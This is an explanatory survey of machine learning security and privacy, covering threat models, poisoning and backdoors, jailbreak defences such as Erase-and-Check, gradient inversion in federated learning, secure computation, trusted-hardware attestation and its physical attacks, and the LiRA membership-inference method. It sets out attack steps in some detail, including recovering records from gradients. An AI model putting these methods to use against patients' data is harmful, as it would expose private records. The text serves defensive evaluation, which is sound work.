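# Evaluating the safety, confidentiality and robustness of machine learning systems across the training pipeline

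## How models are trained, what can be attacked and how a defence is tested

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so it can fail in ways that ordinary software cannot. Its answers can reveal the examples, someone can tamper with the examples before training starts, and a carefully altered input can cause the trained model to make an error that no normal input would cause. A model can also behave harmfully when nobody is attacking it. Researchers test for all of these failures, but mostly in separate groups that make different assumptions about the attacker and report results in different units.

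If a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, removing the names first does not guarantee that the model is safe to release. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a company releases a generator of brain scans and a user types a generic request with no patient details. One of the resulting images nearly duplicates a real patient's scan, with anatomy distinctive enough that someone might identify the person.

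The hospital can't find out by looking at the model either, because the model is a file of numbers. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) examined the secure platforms on which researchers analyse confidential health data, and found that staff relied on manual checks to decide what could leave. It warned that seeing nothing disclosive in a trained model is no grounds for calling it safe. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents software that lets these staff attack a model before it leaves, by trying to work out which records it was trained on. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports releasing a model only to researchers who hold licences for the same data and so could already read the records. That is sensible,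 but it doesn't help a hospital that wants outsiders to use its model.

### The training pipeline

The things that need protecting change as a model is built and deployed. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into data processing, training, testing and deployment. For large models, training usually has two phases, pretraining on a broad collection of data and fine-tuning on a narrower one.

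During data collection, the data needs protection so that outsiders cannot read it and nobody can alter it. Preventing alteration is the harder task. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that in most cases no single organisation controls all the data behind a large general-purpose model. Many datasets are lists of links to files on other people's servers. A hospital that uses only its own records has more control, unless it starts from somebody else's pretrained model.

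Training is a loop. The computer runs a batch of records through the model, measures how far off the predictions are, and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction for each of the model's internal numbers, or weights. It applies the correction and moves on to the next batch. Gradients need protecting because they are computed directly from the records. If the hospital trains alone, they stay on its own machines. If several hospitals train jointly by federated learning, each keeps its own records but sends updates to a central server, so whoever runs the server sees the updates, and a dishonest participant can send corrupt ones. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), group gradients, weights, intermediate calculations and predictions as what an attacker may be able to observe about a model.

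A hospital that fine-tunes a model from an outside supplier faces two risks. The supplied weights may contain a planted flaw, and the fine-tuned weights may carry traces of patient data when they leave the hospital. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that hospitals may fine-tune on records that still identify people. In another of their scenarios, patient data leaks without an attacker. A clinician writing a discharge note accepts an autocomplete suggestion, which inserts a different patient's name and follow-up appointment that the model had memorised.

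Testing measures the model's utility, meaning how well it does its intended job, on records that the hospital held back. Those records need the same secrecy as the rest. They must also stay out of the training set, because a model can score well on cases it has already seen and still do poorly on new ones.

Once the model is deployed, its outputs become the exposed part. The hospital may keep the model inside its own network, put it behind a web page or a programming interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download. This choice decides who can query the model and under what controls. If the hospital publishes the weights, it has hardly any controls left, because it can no longer count queries, refuse a user or take the model back.

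### What the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can afford

Saying that a model resists attack means little without saying which attack. Researchers specify this in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Capability covers both what the attacker can alter and how much of it, for instance how many training samples she can change. Separating access from budget is useful because a defence may hold against a hundred queries and fail against a million.

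An attack's success can depend on what the attacker already knows. Suppose an employer's goal is to learn whether a job applicant has a psychiatric diagnosis. The employer knows the applicant's age and sex, can send prompts to the hospital's public interface and read the replies, and will pay for ten thousand of them. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test of EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's record from its opening entries. The researchers removed any entry directly related to the sensitive condition from each prompt, generated many continuations, and flagged the prompt if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them. With demographic details alone they flagged nobody, so the employer would have learned nothing. With the first 50 entries of the record they flagged 202 prompts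 for mental health conditions, and about 72% of those flags were right, so an insurer holding part of the record might have learned a good deal. Some of that is ordinary inference rather than memory. For example, the model also predicted HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells, much as a doctor might suspect it.

In the NIST taxonomy, an attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge and can only send queries, and grey-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but testers often assume it because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once the attacker learns how the system works. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) uses "white-box" more broadly, for an attacker who has some information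 about the model or its training data. Someone who knows the architecture but not the weights is therefore a white-box attacker in the 2016 paper and a grey-box attacker in NIST's taxonomy, so two "white-box" results may assume attackers with quite different knowledge.

The main types of attack are these:

- Poisoning corrupts a model by inserting or altering training data; in one variety, the backdoor, the planted behaviour appears only when an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose.
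- Evasion alters an input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong, as when small changes to a medical image flip the diagnosis.
- Membership inference decides whether a given record was in the training data.
- Data extraction recovers the content of training records from the model.
- Model stealing, or model extraction, uses a model's answers to build a working copy of it.
- Attacks on availability deny other people timely use of the system, for example with inputs that make each answer slow and costly to compute.

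Membership inference may be a serious risk for a hospital, even though it sounds mild next to data extraction. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues observe that if every patient in the training set attended the same clinic for the same condition, showing that someone was in the set may reveal the condition.

The attacks also differ in the access they require. A backdoor attacker typically needs to influence both the training data and the later inputs, whereas membership inference can work through queries alone. The measures used to test them differ too, and a score on one cannot be converted into a score on another. Sharma and colleagues list accuracy on altered inputs for evasion, the attack success rate for poisoning, and either a mathematical parameter or the model's susceptibility to membership inference for privacy.

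### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Security is the broadest term concerning attackers. A secure system keeps working as intended and protects confidential information while someone tries to make it do otherwise. Robustness is the part of security that concerns correct behaviour when an attacker chooses the inputs. Some definitions of robustness are broader, such as the one in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), which includes the ability to function in unexpected circumstances generally. That would cover a change of equipment, such as a hospital buying a new scanner.

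A model is safe if it does not behave harmfully, whether or not anyone is trying to make it do so. A model that recommends a lethal dose to a nurse asking in good faith is unsafe, even if its security is flawless.

Confidentiality and privacy are the two properties people most often confuse. Confidentiality concerns who can read something, such as a set of records or a file of weights, while privacy concerns what anyone can learn, by any route, about the people in the records. Suppose the hospital rents computers from a cloud company and trains its model using cryptography or isolating hardware, so that the company never sees the records. Even if this protection, called confidentiality in use, works perfectly during training, a stranger could still extract a discharge note from the model once the hospital publishes it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that models trained with methods that enforce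 confidentiality may still be vulnerable to privacy attacks. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), such training discloses information about the data only through the trained model.

### Proofs and attacks as evidence

How would the hospital know that a defence works? Let *R* be the success rate of the best possible attack within some fixed threat model. Nobody can measure *R* directly, because nobody can try every attack. A mathematical proof may show that *R* is at most some level *U*, provided its assumptions hold. An actual attack that succeeds at rate *L* shows that *R* is at least *L*. So

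*L* ≤ *R* ≤ *U*,

and the truth lies somewhere in the gap. The comparison makes sense only if both numbers refer to the same threat model and measure the same kind of success.

Suppose a membership inference attack correctly identifies 40 of the hospital's 1,000 training patients and wrongly flags almost no one else. Then at least 4% of the patients are exposed to an attacker of that kind, and a better attack might identify 300. An attack that identifies no one gives a lower bound of *L* = 0, which holds for every model, including very leaky ones. How informative a failed attack is therefore depends on the effort behind it, particularly on whether the attacker designed it with full knowledge of the defence (an adaptive attack).

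Proofs, by contrast, cover every attack, but only within their assumptions. The main example for leakage is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change what training produces. For hostile inputs, *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes Erase-and-Check, a defence guaranteed to detect harmful prompts carrying an adversarial suffix, which is text that an attacker adds to get past the safeguards. The guarantee holds only for suffixes up to a given length, and the check needs more computation as that length increases. A valid bound can also be too weak to be useful, such as a proof that at most 95% of patients are exposed.

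Such proofs are scarce. Vassilev and colleagues state that the widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, which would hold regardless of the attacker's computing power. Developers adopt most defences because the defences appear to work.

Even a severe test is not a substitute for proof. Biggio and colleagues wrote that simulating an attacker with perfect knowledge gives a lower bound on a classifier's performance under attack, which amounts to an upper bound on the damage. That follows only if the simulated attacker finds the best available attack. Their search used gradient descent, a step-by-step method that can settle on a good attack and miss a better one. A white-box test makes *L* larger, and so more useful, but *L* is still only a lower bound on the damage.

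*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that attack papers also have less to prove than defence papers. Attack claims "need only be existential", meaning that the attack has to work in one setting, while defence claims are implicitly universal, meaning that the defence has to hold in all of them. Its example is gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training records from gradients, which is often strongest when each batch holds a single record. A paper can report that result correctly, but a defender still has to consider every other batch size. The single-record result also doesn't measure the risk to a hospital that trains on batches of several hundred records.

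### A complaint from 2014 that surveys still make

In 2014 Biggio and colleagues observed that researchers had tested spam filters and network intrusion detectors by different criteria, so evaluation in a new application "often must begin anew". Two years later Papernot and colleagues called the work "fragmented across several research communities". Both papers proposed a common framework, but evidently neither became standard. NIST's 2025 edition describes results on defences against evasion and poisoning as "routinely incomparable" because reliable benchmarks are lacking. In 2026 Wang and Luan wrote in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that existing studies "largely treat these threats in isolation", and *Auto-ART* (2026) blamed evaluation practice for robustness claims that fail under stronger attacks.

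These works may overstate the field's disarray, since nearly all of them go on to propose a unifying framework or tool of their own. The complaint also fits some areas better than others. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) reports that research on evasion has clear threat models but finds no equivalent for model stealing. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) still found that stealing experiments differed in threat model, dataset and metric, and were often run with ad hoc scripts.

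Work on cryptographic protection assumes a curious provider, while work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, assumes an honest provider and a malicious user. A hospital could pass the standard test from each literature without anyone having considered both opponents at once. The best evidence of this gap comes from Zhou and colleagues, who coded 120 studies of language models that companies offer as online services. Only 7 looked at more than one layer of the service, all 7 addressed a single security goal, and none tested how protections at different layers work in combination. The sample does not cover the whole field, because the team included only representative studies of attacks on model behaviour, the most crowded area. Adding more jailbreak papers would probably not raise the count of 7.

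## Keeping data and weights secret while training runs

A hospital that rents computers to train a model has to put its records on someone else's machines. Encrypting the files in storage and in transit does not fully protect them, because an ordinary processor can only work on decrypted data. Confidentiality in use means keeping the data and the weights secret from whoever runs or shares the computation. It does not limit leakage, which is what the finished model reveals about its training data. Preventing leakage is also not enough on its own, because a cloud employee could still copy every record during training.

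The hospital can hide the data with cryptography, train inside hardware that locks out the machine's owner, or keep the records on site and send out only gradients. These approaches rely on very different assumptions.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

With homomorphic encryption, the hospital encrypts its records, sends them to the cloud company and keeps the key. The company computes on the encrypted values and returns an encrypted result, which only the hospital can decrypt. *Confidential machine learning on untrusted platforms* (Sharma and Chen, 2021) describes additive schemes, in which anyone holding the encryptions E(*a*) and E(*b*) can produce E(*a* + *b*) without learning *a* or *b*. Training a neural network also requires long chains of multiplications, which take much more computation than additions. Some schemes support both operations, but Sharma and Chen judged one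 popular family suitable for only one to three successive multiplications.

Secure multi-party computation divides the work among several parties so that none of them sees the data. Suppose the hospital wants two servers to add the blood pressure readings 140 and 155, using arithmetic that wraps around at 1,000. It splits 140 into a random number, 713, and a second number, 427, chosen so that the two add up to 1,140, which wraps to 140. It splits 155 into 268 and 887 in the same way. Server A gets 713 and 268, server B gets 427 and 887, and neither server can learn anything about the readings from its pair. A's numbers add up to 981, and B's add up to 1,314, which wraps to 314. The hospital adds those two totals and gets 1,295, which wraps to 295, the correct sum.

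Multiplication is harder, because each server holds only part of each number. A standard solution gives the servers, in advance, shares of two random numbers *u* and *v* and of their product *uv*. To multiply *x* by *y*, the servers reveal *d* = *x* − *u* and *e* = *y* − *v*, which look random because *u* and *v* are random. Then

*xy* = *de* + *dv* + *eu* + *uv*,

and each server can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. The servers have to exchange messages for every multiplication, and somebody has to prepare the random numbers. Garbled circuits take another route: one party builds an encrypted version of the whole calculation and another party evaluates it. They can express any function, but Sharma and Chen found their communication costs high.

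Most of these methods assume honest-but-curious parties, who follow the protocol exactly but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Methods that use two servers also assume that the servers do not collude. If the servers combine the data they hold, they can recover every reading, so a hospital that rents both from the same company gains very little protection.

### What a proof of secrecy covers

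Cryptographers define security by comparing what a party sees with what it was entitled to learn. Let *f* be the function that the parties want to compute on their joint inputs *x*. Server A's view consists of its own input, its random choices and every message it receives. The protocol is secure against an honest-but-curious A if there is an efficient program, the simulator, that takes only A's input *x*<sub>A</sub> and A's prescribed output *f*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and produces a fake view that no efficient test can tell from a real one:

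Sim(*x*<sub>A</sub>, *f*<sub>A</sub>(*x*)) ≈ View<sub>A</sub>(*x*), for every *x*.

If the simulator exists, A could have learned anything it gets from the real messages by running the simulator on its own. In the blood pressure example, the simulator only has to pick two random numbers between 0 and 999, which is exactly what A receives. For parties who may break the rules, the definition compares the real protocol with an imaginary one in which a trusted outsider does the whole calculation.

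The definition allows the parties to learn the output. If *f* means "train a model on these records and publish it", a protocol can fully satisfy the definition even if the published model reproduces the records. A proof of this kind therefore puts a very strong upper bound on what escapes during training, but it doesn't limit leakage through the published model.

The proof establishes secrecy, subject to its assumptions, so experiments on these protocols mostly measure running time, the amount of data exchanged, the number of rounds of messages and any accuracy lost to approximation. The overhead is often prohibitive. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) put it at up to 10,000 times for homomorphic encryption, with even simple image classifiers taking minutes to run. They also point out that homomorphic encryption does not protect integrity, so the hospital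 could not tell whether the company had run the right calculation. Faster designs combine several techniques, but some gain speed by protecting less. Sharma and Chen found methods that exposed the finished model or the training labels, which in a hospital's dataset may be the patients' diagnoses.

### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and can prove which program is running. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the owner's operating system never holds. This is far cheaper than cryptography because the processor still computes on ordinary numbers internally. The proof of what is running is known as remote attestation. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how it works on a machine that combines an Intel processor with an NVIDIA graphics processor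 (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the work in training:

1. As the protected virtual machine starts, the hardware takes measurements (in effect, fingerprints) of the software it loads.
2. The Intel side signs a report of these measurements with a key that Intel has certified.
3. Software inside the virtual machine sends the GPU a fresh random number. The GPU returns a signed report that includes the number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. Its signing key traces back to an identity key built into the chip.
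4. A verifier checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has revoked the certificates, and compares the measurements with the expected values.
5. If everything matches, a key service releases the key that decrypts the training data.

The hospital has to decide what the attestation should measure. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, software many cloud companies use to manage programs, can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and read the data there. The attestation would still be valid, because the right virtual machine did start. Their system also measures the training program, gives the decryption key only to that program, and disables the tools that can copy its memory.

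No proof comparable to the simulation argument covers a whole chip, so the hospital has to rely on the manufacturer's design and the fact that known attacks have failed. One weakness is side channels, which are indirect signals, such as timing or memory access patterns, that let an observer infer what a program is doing. Schambach and colleagues exclude side channels from their threat model but mention some mitigations. NVIDIA disables precise timers and profiling tools in protected mode to block some of these signals.

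Physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026 are a more direct challenge. An attacker with access to the server fits a small device between the processor and its memory, then observes or replays the encrypted traffic. In many of these products, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so the attacker can recognise repeated values without the key. Researchers have used such patterns to recover the keys that sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker produce a valid report for an unprotected machine. Schambach and colleagues list memory probing among the attacks their system should withstand, and that assumption now looks doubtful. A hospital relying on this hardware needs to know who can open the server's case, and attestation reports do not normally include that information.

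### What hardware protection costs

The performance penalty of confidential computing is easier to measure than its security, but it is still easy to measure badly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each workload twice on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, keeping the disks, model files and GPUs the same and changing only the confidential-computing settings. They restarted the machine between runs because a GPU left in a bad state by earlier work could distort the result. One early, uncontrolled run had shown a 16% penalty on a workload whose true penalty was 2%.

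| Workload | Cost of switching protection on |
|---|---|
| Answering prompts, one GPU, software as shipped | 34 to 39% less output |
| Answering prompts, one GPU, patched software | Usually about 1% less output, or no measurable loss |
| Answering prompts, four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% less output |
| Answering prompts, eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% less output |
| Training, eight GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 11 to 13% more time per step |
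| Training, eight GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic | 24% more time per step |

The large penalty for stock software comes mainly from waiting. After producing each token (a word or piece of a word), the GPU copies it to the main processor. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the copy. With protection on, the software waits for the copy to finish, and in one test GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. The patch moves the copying to a separate worker. Asad and Grunseid report that it cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed. The single-GPU rows in the table are not a clean before-and-after comparison because one model has 8 billion parameters and the other has 72 billion.

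Encryption adds more overhead to training than to answering prompts, because GPUs training together exchange large amounts of data at every step and the hardware has to encrypt all of it. Software patches don't remove this overhead. The 1 to 3% figure for answering prompts also depends on the workload. With replies of only 256 tokens, the overhead on eight GPUs was about 14%.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in low figures, but the paired design makes their comparison fairly convincing. Other measurements vary a lot. Chrapek and colleagues found a 4 to 8% loss on the older H100 GPU, and under 10% on Intel processors without a GPU. Schambach and colleagues call their own system's overhead negligible, but their baseline is a virtual machine that is already confidential. Compared with an unprotected machine, throughput on an H200 GPU was 35 to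 63% lower, and the gap shrank as they processed more requests at once. That pattern fits a fixed delay at every step, so their software may have had a problem similar to the one Asad and Grunseid patched.

A slowdown of 10 to 13% seems acceptable for a hospital that can train on one machine. The benchmark doesn't cover training across many machines, where protected mode blocks the fastest route between a GPU and the network. It also assumes the security guarantee holds, so these figures don't show whether the protection works.

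### Federated learning and secure aggregation

Federated learning avoids moving the records at all. In each round, as Wainakh, Zimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited*, set out, a server selects some of the participants and sends them the current model. Each participant computes an update on its own data and returns it. The server then combines the updates:

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* − *η* Σ (*n*<sub>k</sub>/*n*) *g*<sub>k</sub>.

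Here *W* is the current set of weights, *η* is the step size, *g*<sub>k</sub> is the gradient from hospital *k*, *n*<sub>k</sub> is that hospital's number of records and *n* is the total number of records.

Secure aggregation hides the individual gradients from the server and reveals only their sum. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the updates 5, 7 and 9. Each pair secretly agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the masks are 40 for A and B, 13 for A and C, and 28 for B and C, then A sends 5 + 40 + 13 = 58, B sends 7 − 40 + 28 = −5, and C sends 9 − 13 − 28 = −32. The masks cancel and the total is 21. Real systems do this for every weight, using arithmetic that wraps around, and need a way to remove the masks of a participant who drops out. (Hiding individual updates also hides poisoned ones.)

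The sum of the updates can still reveal something. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) derives an upper bound on this leakage in terms of mutual information, which measures how much an observer can learn about one quantity from another. Its main result assumes an honest-but-curious server, no collusion between the server and participants, and no dropouts. The number of participants also matters, because with only two hospitals, either one can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's.

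Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, point out that the right defence depends on whether the server is trusted, curious or partly compromised. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* favours having hospitals send encrypted records to a single trusted execution environment, arguing that federated learning needs more communication, produces less accurate models and cannot ensure that participants contribute genuine data. This requires trusting the chip instead of the server's operator, which is less attractive since the recent physical attacks.

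### How a gradient reveals a record

In some networks, a record can be recovered from its gradient with one division. Suppose the first layer is fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives the whole record *x*. Neuron *j* computes *w*<sub>j</sub>·*x* + *b*<sub>j</sub>, where *w*<sub>j</sub> is its list of weights and *b*<sub>j</sub> is a constant called the bias. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss (the model's error) is *c*<sub>j</sub>*x* for the weights and *c*<sub>j</sub> for the bias, where *c*<sub>j</sub> is a number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives *x* exactly, provided *c*<sub>j</sub> isn't zero.

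Batching several records together normally protects them, because their gradients add up and the division gives a mixture of the records. However, many networks use ReLU neurons, and a record contributes to such a neuron's gradient only if it activates the neuron. If just one record in the batch activates a neuron, the division still recovers that record exactly.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, extended this into a chain. Once the attacker has one record, she uses her own copy of the model to calculate its contribution to the gradient and subtracts it. If that record and one other had activated the same neuron, she can now recover the other and repeat the process. An attacker who only observed the gradients recovered 94 to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard collection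 of photographs. Earlier attacks of this type recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker could tamper with the model.

Most networks for images and text don't begin with a fully connected layer, so attackers usually search for the record instead. They start from a random guess, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until its gradient matches the one they observed. In symbols, they look for

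arg min<sub>x</sub> *D*(∇*L*(*x*), *g*),

where *g* is the observed gradient, ∇*L*(*x*) is the gradient of the guess and *D* is a measure of distance. *TIGER* (2026) explains why this works less well on text: pixels can change gradually but words can't, and the number of possible word sequences grows quickly with the length of the text and the size of the batch.

### Scoring a reconstruction

When an attack recovers records exactly, researchers can count them. Approximate reconstructions need a measure of similarity, and *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) uses five for images. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between pixels. PSNR expresses this error on a logarithmic scale, as 10 log<sub>10</sub>(*M*²/MSE), where *M* is the largest possible pixel value. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, and equals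 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares how a neural network represents the two images, and a lower score means they are more similar. KL divergence, as used there, compares the labels that a classifier predicts for the two images. For text, researchers count recovered tokens or use ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words the two texts share.

These scores can mislead. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) obtained an SSIM of 0.054 for small-image reconstructions with recognisable content and 0.041 for others with none. On larger photographs, a reconstruction with no discernible objects scored 0.343. An SSIM threshold chosen on one dataset could therefore classify the results on another completely wrongly. Valadi and colleagues also judged the images by eye. None of these measures captures whether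 somebody could identify a patient or learn her diagnosis, which is what she would care about.

### How far the attacks depend on favourable conditions

Since at least 2022, researchers have questioned whether these attacks are realistic. That year, Wainakh and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on attacks against federated learning and found that every paper's evaluation had at least one questionable assumption or flaw. Some attacks worked only when each batch held a single record. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) concluded that gradient inversion poses a limited threat to practical systems.

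Valadi and colleagues carried out the most detailed recent re-evaluation. They gave the attacker generous conditions: usually one image per batch, a single training step and knowledge of the correct label. Of five modern image classifiers in their standard form, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable image, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result almost to noise. Attacks on three object detectors failed completely under normal training. Small design choices had a large effect. The older network ResNet-18 was vulnerable or resistant depending on the order of operations inside each block, and the attacker could recover images from the vulnerable version even with batches of 16.

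To check that the failures were not just due to a weak attack, Valadi and colleagues moved step by step from random noise to the true image and tested whether each step improved the gradient match more than random steps of the same size. For the detectors in normal training, a random step did at least as well about 90% of the time, so the gradient match gave the attack almost no guidance towards the image. One detector was vulnerable in an unusual training mode, but the attack succeeded only in double-precision arithmetic. At ordinary precision it produced a uniform image, which a tester could easily have mistaken for evidence of safety.

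Several attacks from 2026 suggest the opposite. *MineGrad* (2026) targets LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. On five text datasets, it recovered at least 97.8% of tokens from batches of 8 and between 41.6 and 52.2% from batches of 64. The results for batches of 64 fall well short of readable records, since a common word counts as much as a surname, but recovery declined much more slowly than it did with Swin-T. *SOMP* (2026) also found that text reconstruction gets worse as batches grow, though less sharply than with earlier methods. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks LoRA updates from image models using an image generator trained on similar pictures. Valadi and colleagues excluded that kind of help and say their conclusions do not extend to it.

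Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's result concerns a different kind of network from the re-evaluations, although it seems to contradict them. They attacked a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and a fully connected first layer, after a single training step on one batch. Although their abstract refers to an "honestly trained network", the passive tests used randomly initialised weights, as at the start of training. Few people would use such a network for photographs, but a fully connected first layer is an ordinary choice for tables of patient data. The passive attack also recovered a complete batch of 64 records from a tabular dataset.

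A server can tamper with the model to make it leak more data. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that participants run statistical checks on the model before training it, and argues that these attacks are then no serious threat. The checks cannot catch a server that observes without changing the model.

The evidence suggests that a hospital training a large, modern image model on batches of many scans faces a low risk from attackers who lack a good image generator. It does not support the same conclusion for tabular models, for text, or for the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging, which Valadi and colleagues say resemble the designs they found vulnerable. They also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded in 2023 that the shared weights might expose patient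 information, and the project was not extended. The authority's concern looks reasonable in hindsight, because the model used tabular data. With only two providers, secure aggregation would not have hidden their updates from each other.

### What could an attestation tell a patient?

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* leaves open what would be a good measure of an attacker's ability to corrupt a model trained inside trusted hardware on data from authenticated sources, and how to assess it accurately. If every record provably comes from a hospital's own system, an attacker can't simply invent patients, but might still choose which genuine records to submit or get false entries into the system. According to the survey, the answer will probably differ between fields, because the source system determines what an attacker can change. For a hospital, a useful measure might be the number of authenticated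 records an attacker could influence at a given cost. An attack success rate measured with freely invented records would probably overstate the danger.

The survey also discusses which attestations would give meaningful privacy assurance to someone who contributes data. It suggests that a patient's software could check, before sending anything, that the training program uses differential privacy, deletes the data afterwards, or releases the model only to approved hospitals. The first guarantee would limit leakage as well as protect the data during training, provided the program implements differential privacy correctly and with strict enough settings.

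Even a correct program can be misused. Sharma and Chen describe an adversary who runs a training protocol selectively on one person's data and draws conclusions about her from the resulting model. Every such run could carry a valid attestation. To prevent this, the program would have to require a minimum number of contributors and limit how often it trains on the same records. The survey warns, in a discussion of AI agents, that whoever operates the hardware may be able to return a protected program to an earlier state. This could reset the count of past runs unless the count is also kept somewhere the operator can't change it. An attestation also identifies the program only by its fingerprint, so the person whose data is used still depends on someone competent having read the code.

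## Measuring what a finished model reveals

A hospital that kept its records secret throughout training still has to find out what the finished model reveals about them. The usual test is membership inference, which means guessing whether a given record was in the training data. This test is convenient because the hospital knows which records were used and can score every guess.

### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

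Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of records, then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or draw a fresh one from the same population. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, can query the model and draw more records from the population, and must decide whether the model trained on that record. In statistical terms, this is a hypothesis test.

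The simplest attack uses only the loss, the model's error on the record. Training lowers the loss on training records, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss is low. But some records are easy for any competent model. A model may have a low loss on a routine chest X-ray it wasn't trained on, and a high loss on an unusual one it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on a model trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, only 48% were members, slightly below the 50% expected from picking images at random.

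Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, instead estimates how a model would treat this particular record in each case:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the hospital's and trains many "shadow" models that imitate the target. Half of them train on the record in question and half do not. Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256.
2. He runs the record through every shadow model, notes the confidence *p* that each one assigns to the correct label, and converts it to *φ* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The converted scores roughly follow a bell curve, which the raw confidences do not.
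3. He fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the record, with mean *μ*<sub>in</sub> and variance *σ*²<sub>in</sub>, and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. He queries the hospital's model and computes its score *s* in the same way.
5. He takes the ratio

Λ = N(*s*; *μ*<sub>in</sub>, *σ*²<sub>in</sub>) / N(*s*; *μ*<sub>out</sub>, *σ*²<sub>out</sub>),

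where N is the height of the fitted curve at *s*, and guesses "member" if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the shadow models average a score of 4 with a patient's record and 1 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The hospital's model is 97% confident, so *s* is about 3.5 and Λ is about *e*³, or 20. That score is about 20 times as likely if the model trained on the record than if it didn't. For an easier record, the averages might be 4.2 and 4.0. The same 97% confidence would give a ratio of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way.

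By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test beats the exact likelihood ratio at a given false positive rate. That guarantee doesn't apply to LiRA, because it reduces the whole model to one score and approximates the two distributions. LiRA also takes a lot of computation, since the attacker has to train new models for each batch of records. An "offline" version takes less. It uses only shadow models trained without the record and checks whether the target model's score is suspiciously high. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, it found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

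### Why average scores mislead

Two hypothetical attackers each examine 1,000 of the hospital's training patients and 1,000 outsiders. The first flags 600 patients and 400 outsiders as members, a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. The second flags 200 patients and no outsiders. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members and the share of non-members that an attack classifies correctly, so both attackers score 60%, the first from (60% + 60%)/2 and the second from (20% + 100%)/2.

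Only the second attacker can name anyone with certainty. His advantage grows when members are rare, as they usually are. If there are 99,000 outsiders, the first attacker flags 39,600 of them, and only about 1.5% of the people he flags are patients. Everyone the second attacker flags is still a patient, provided his false positive rate is zero.

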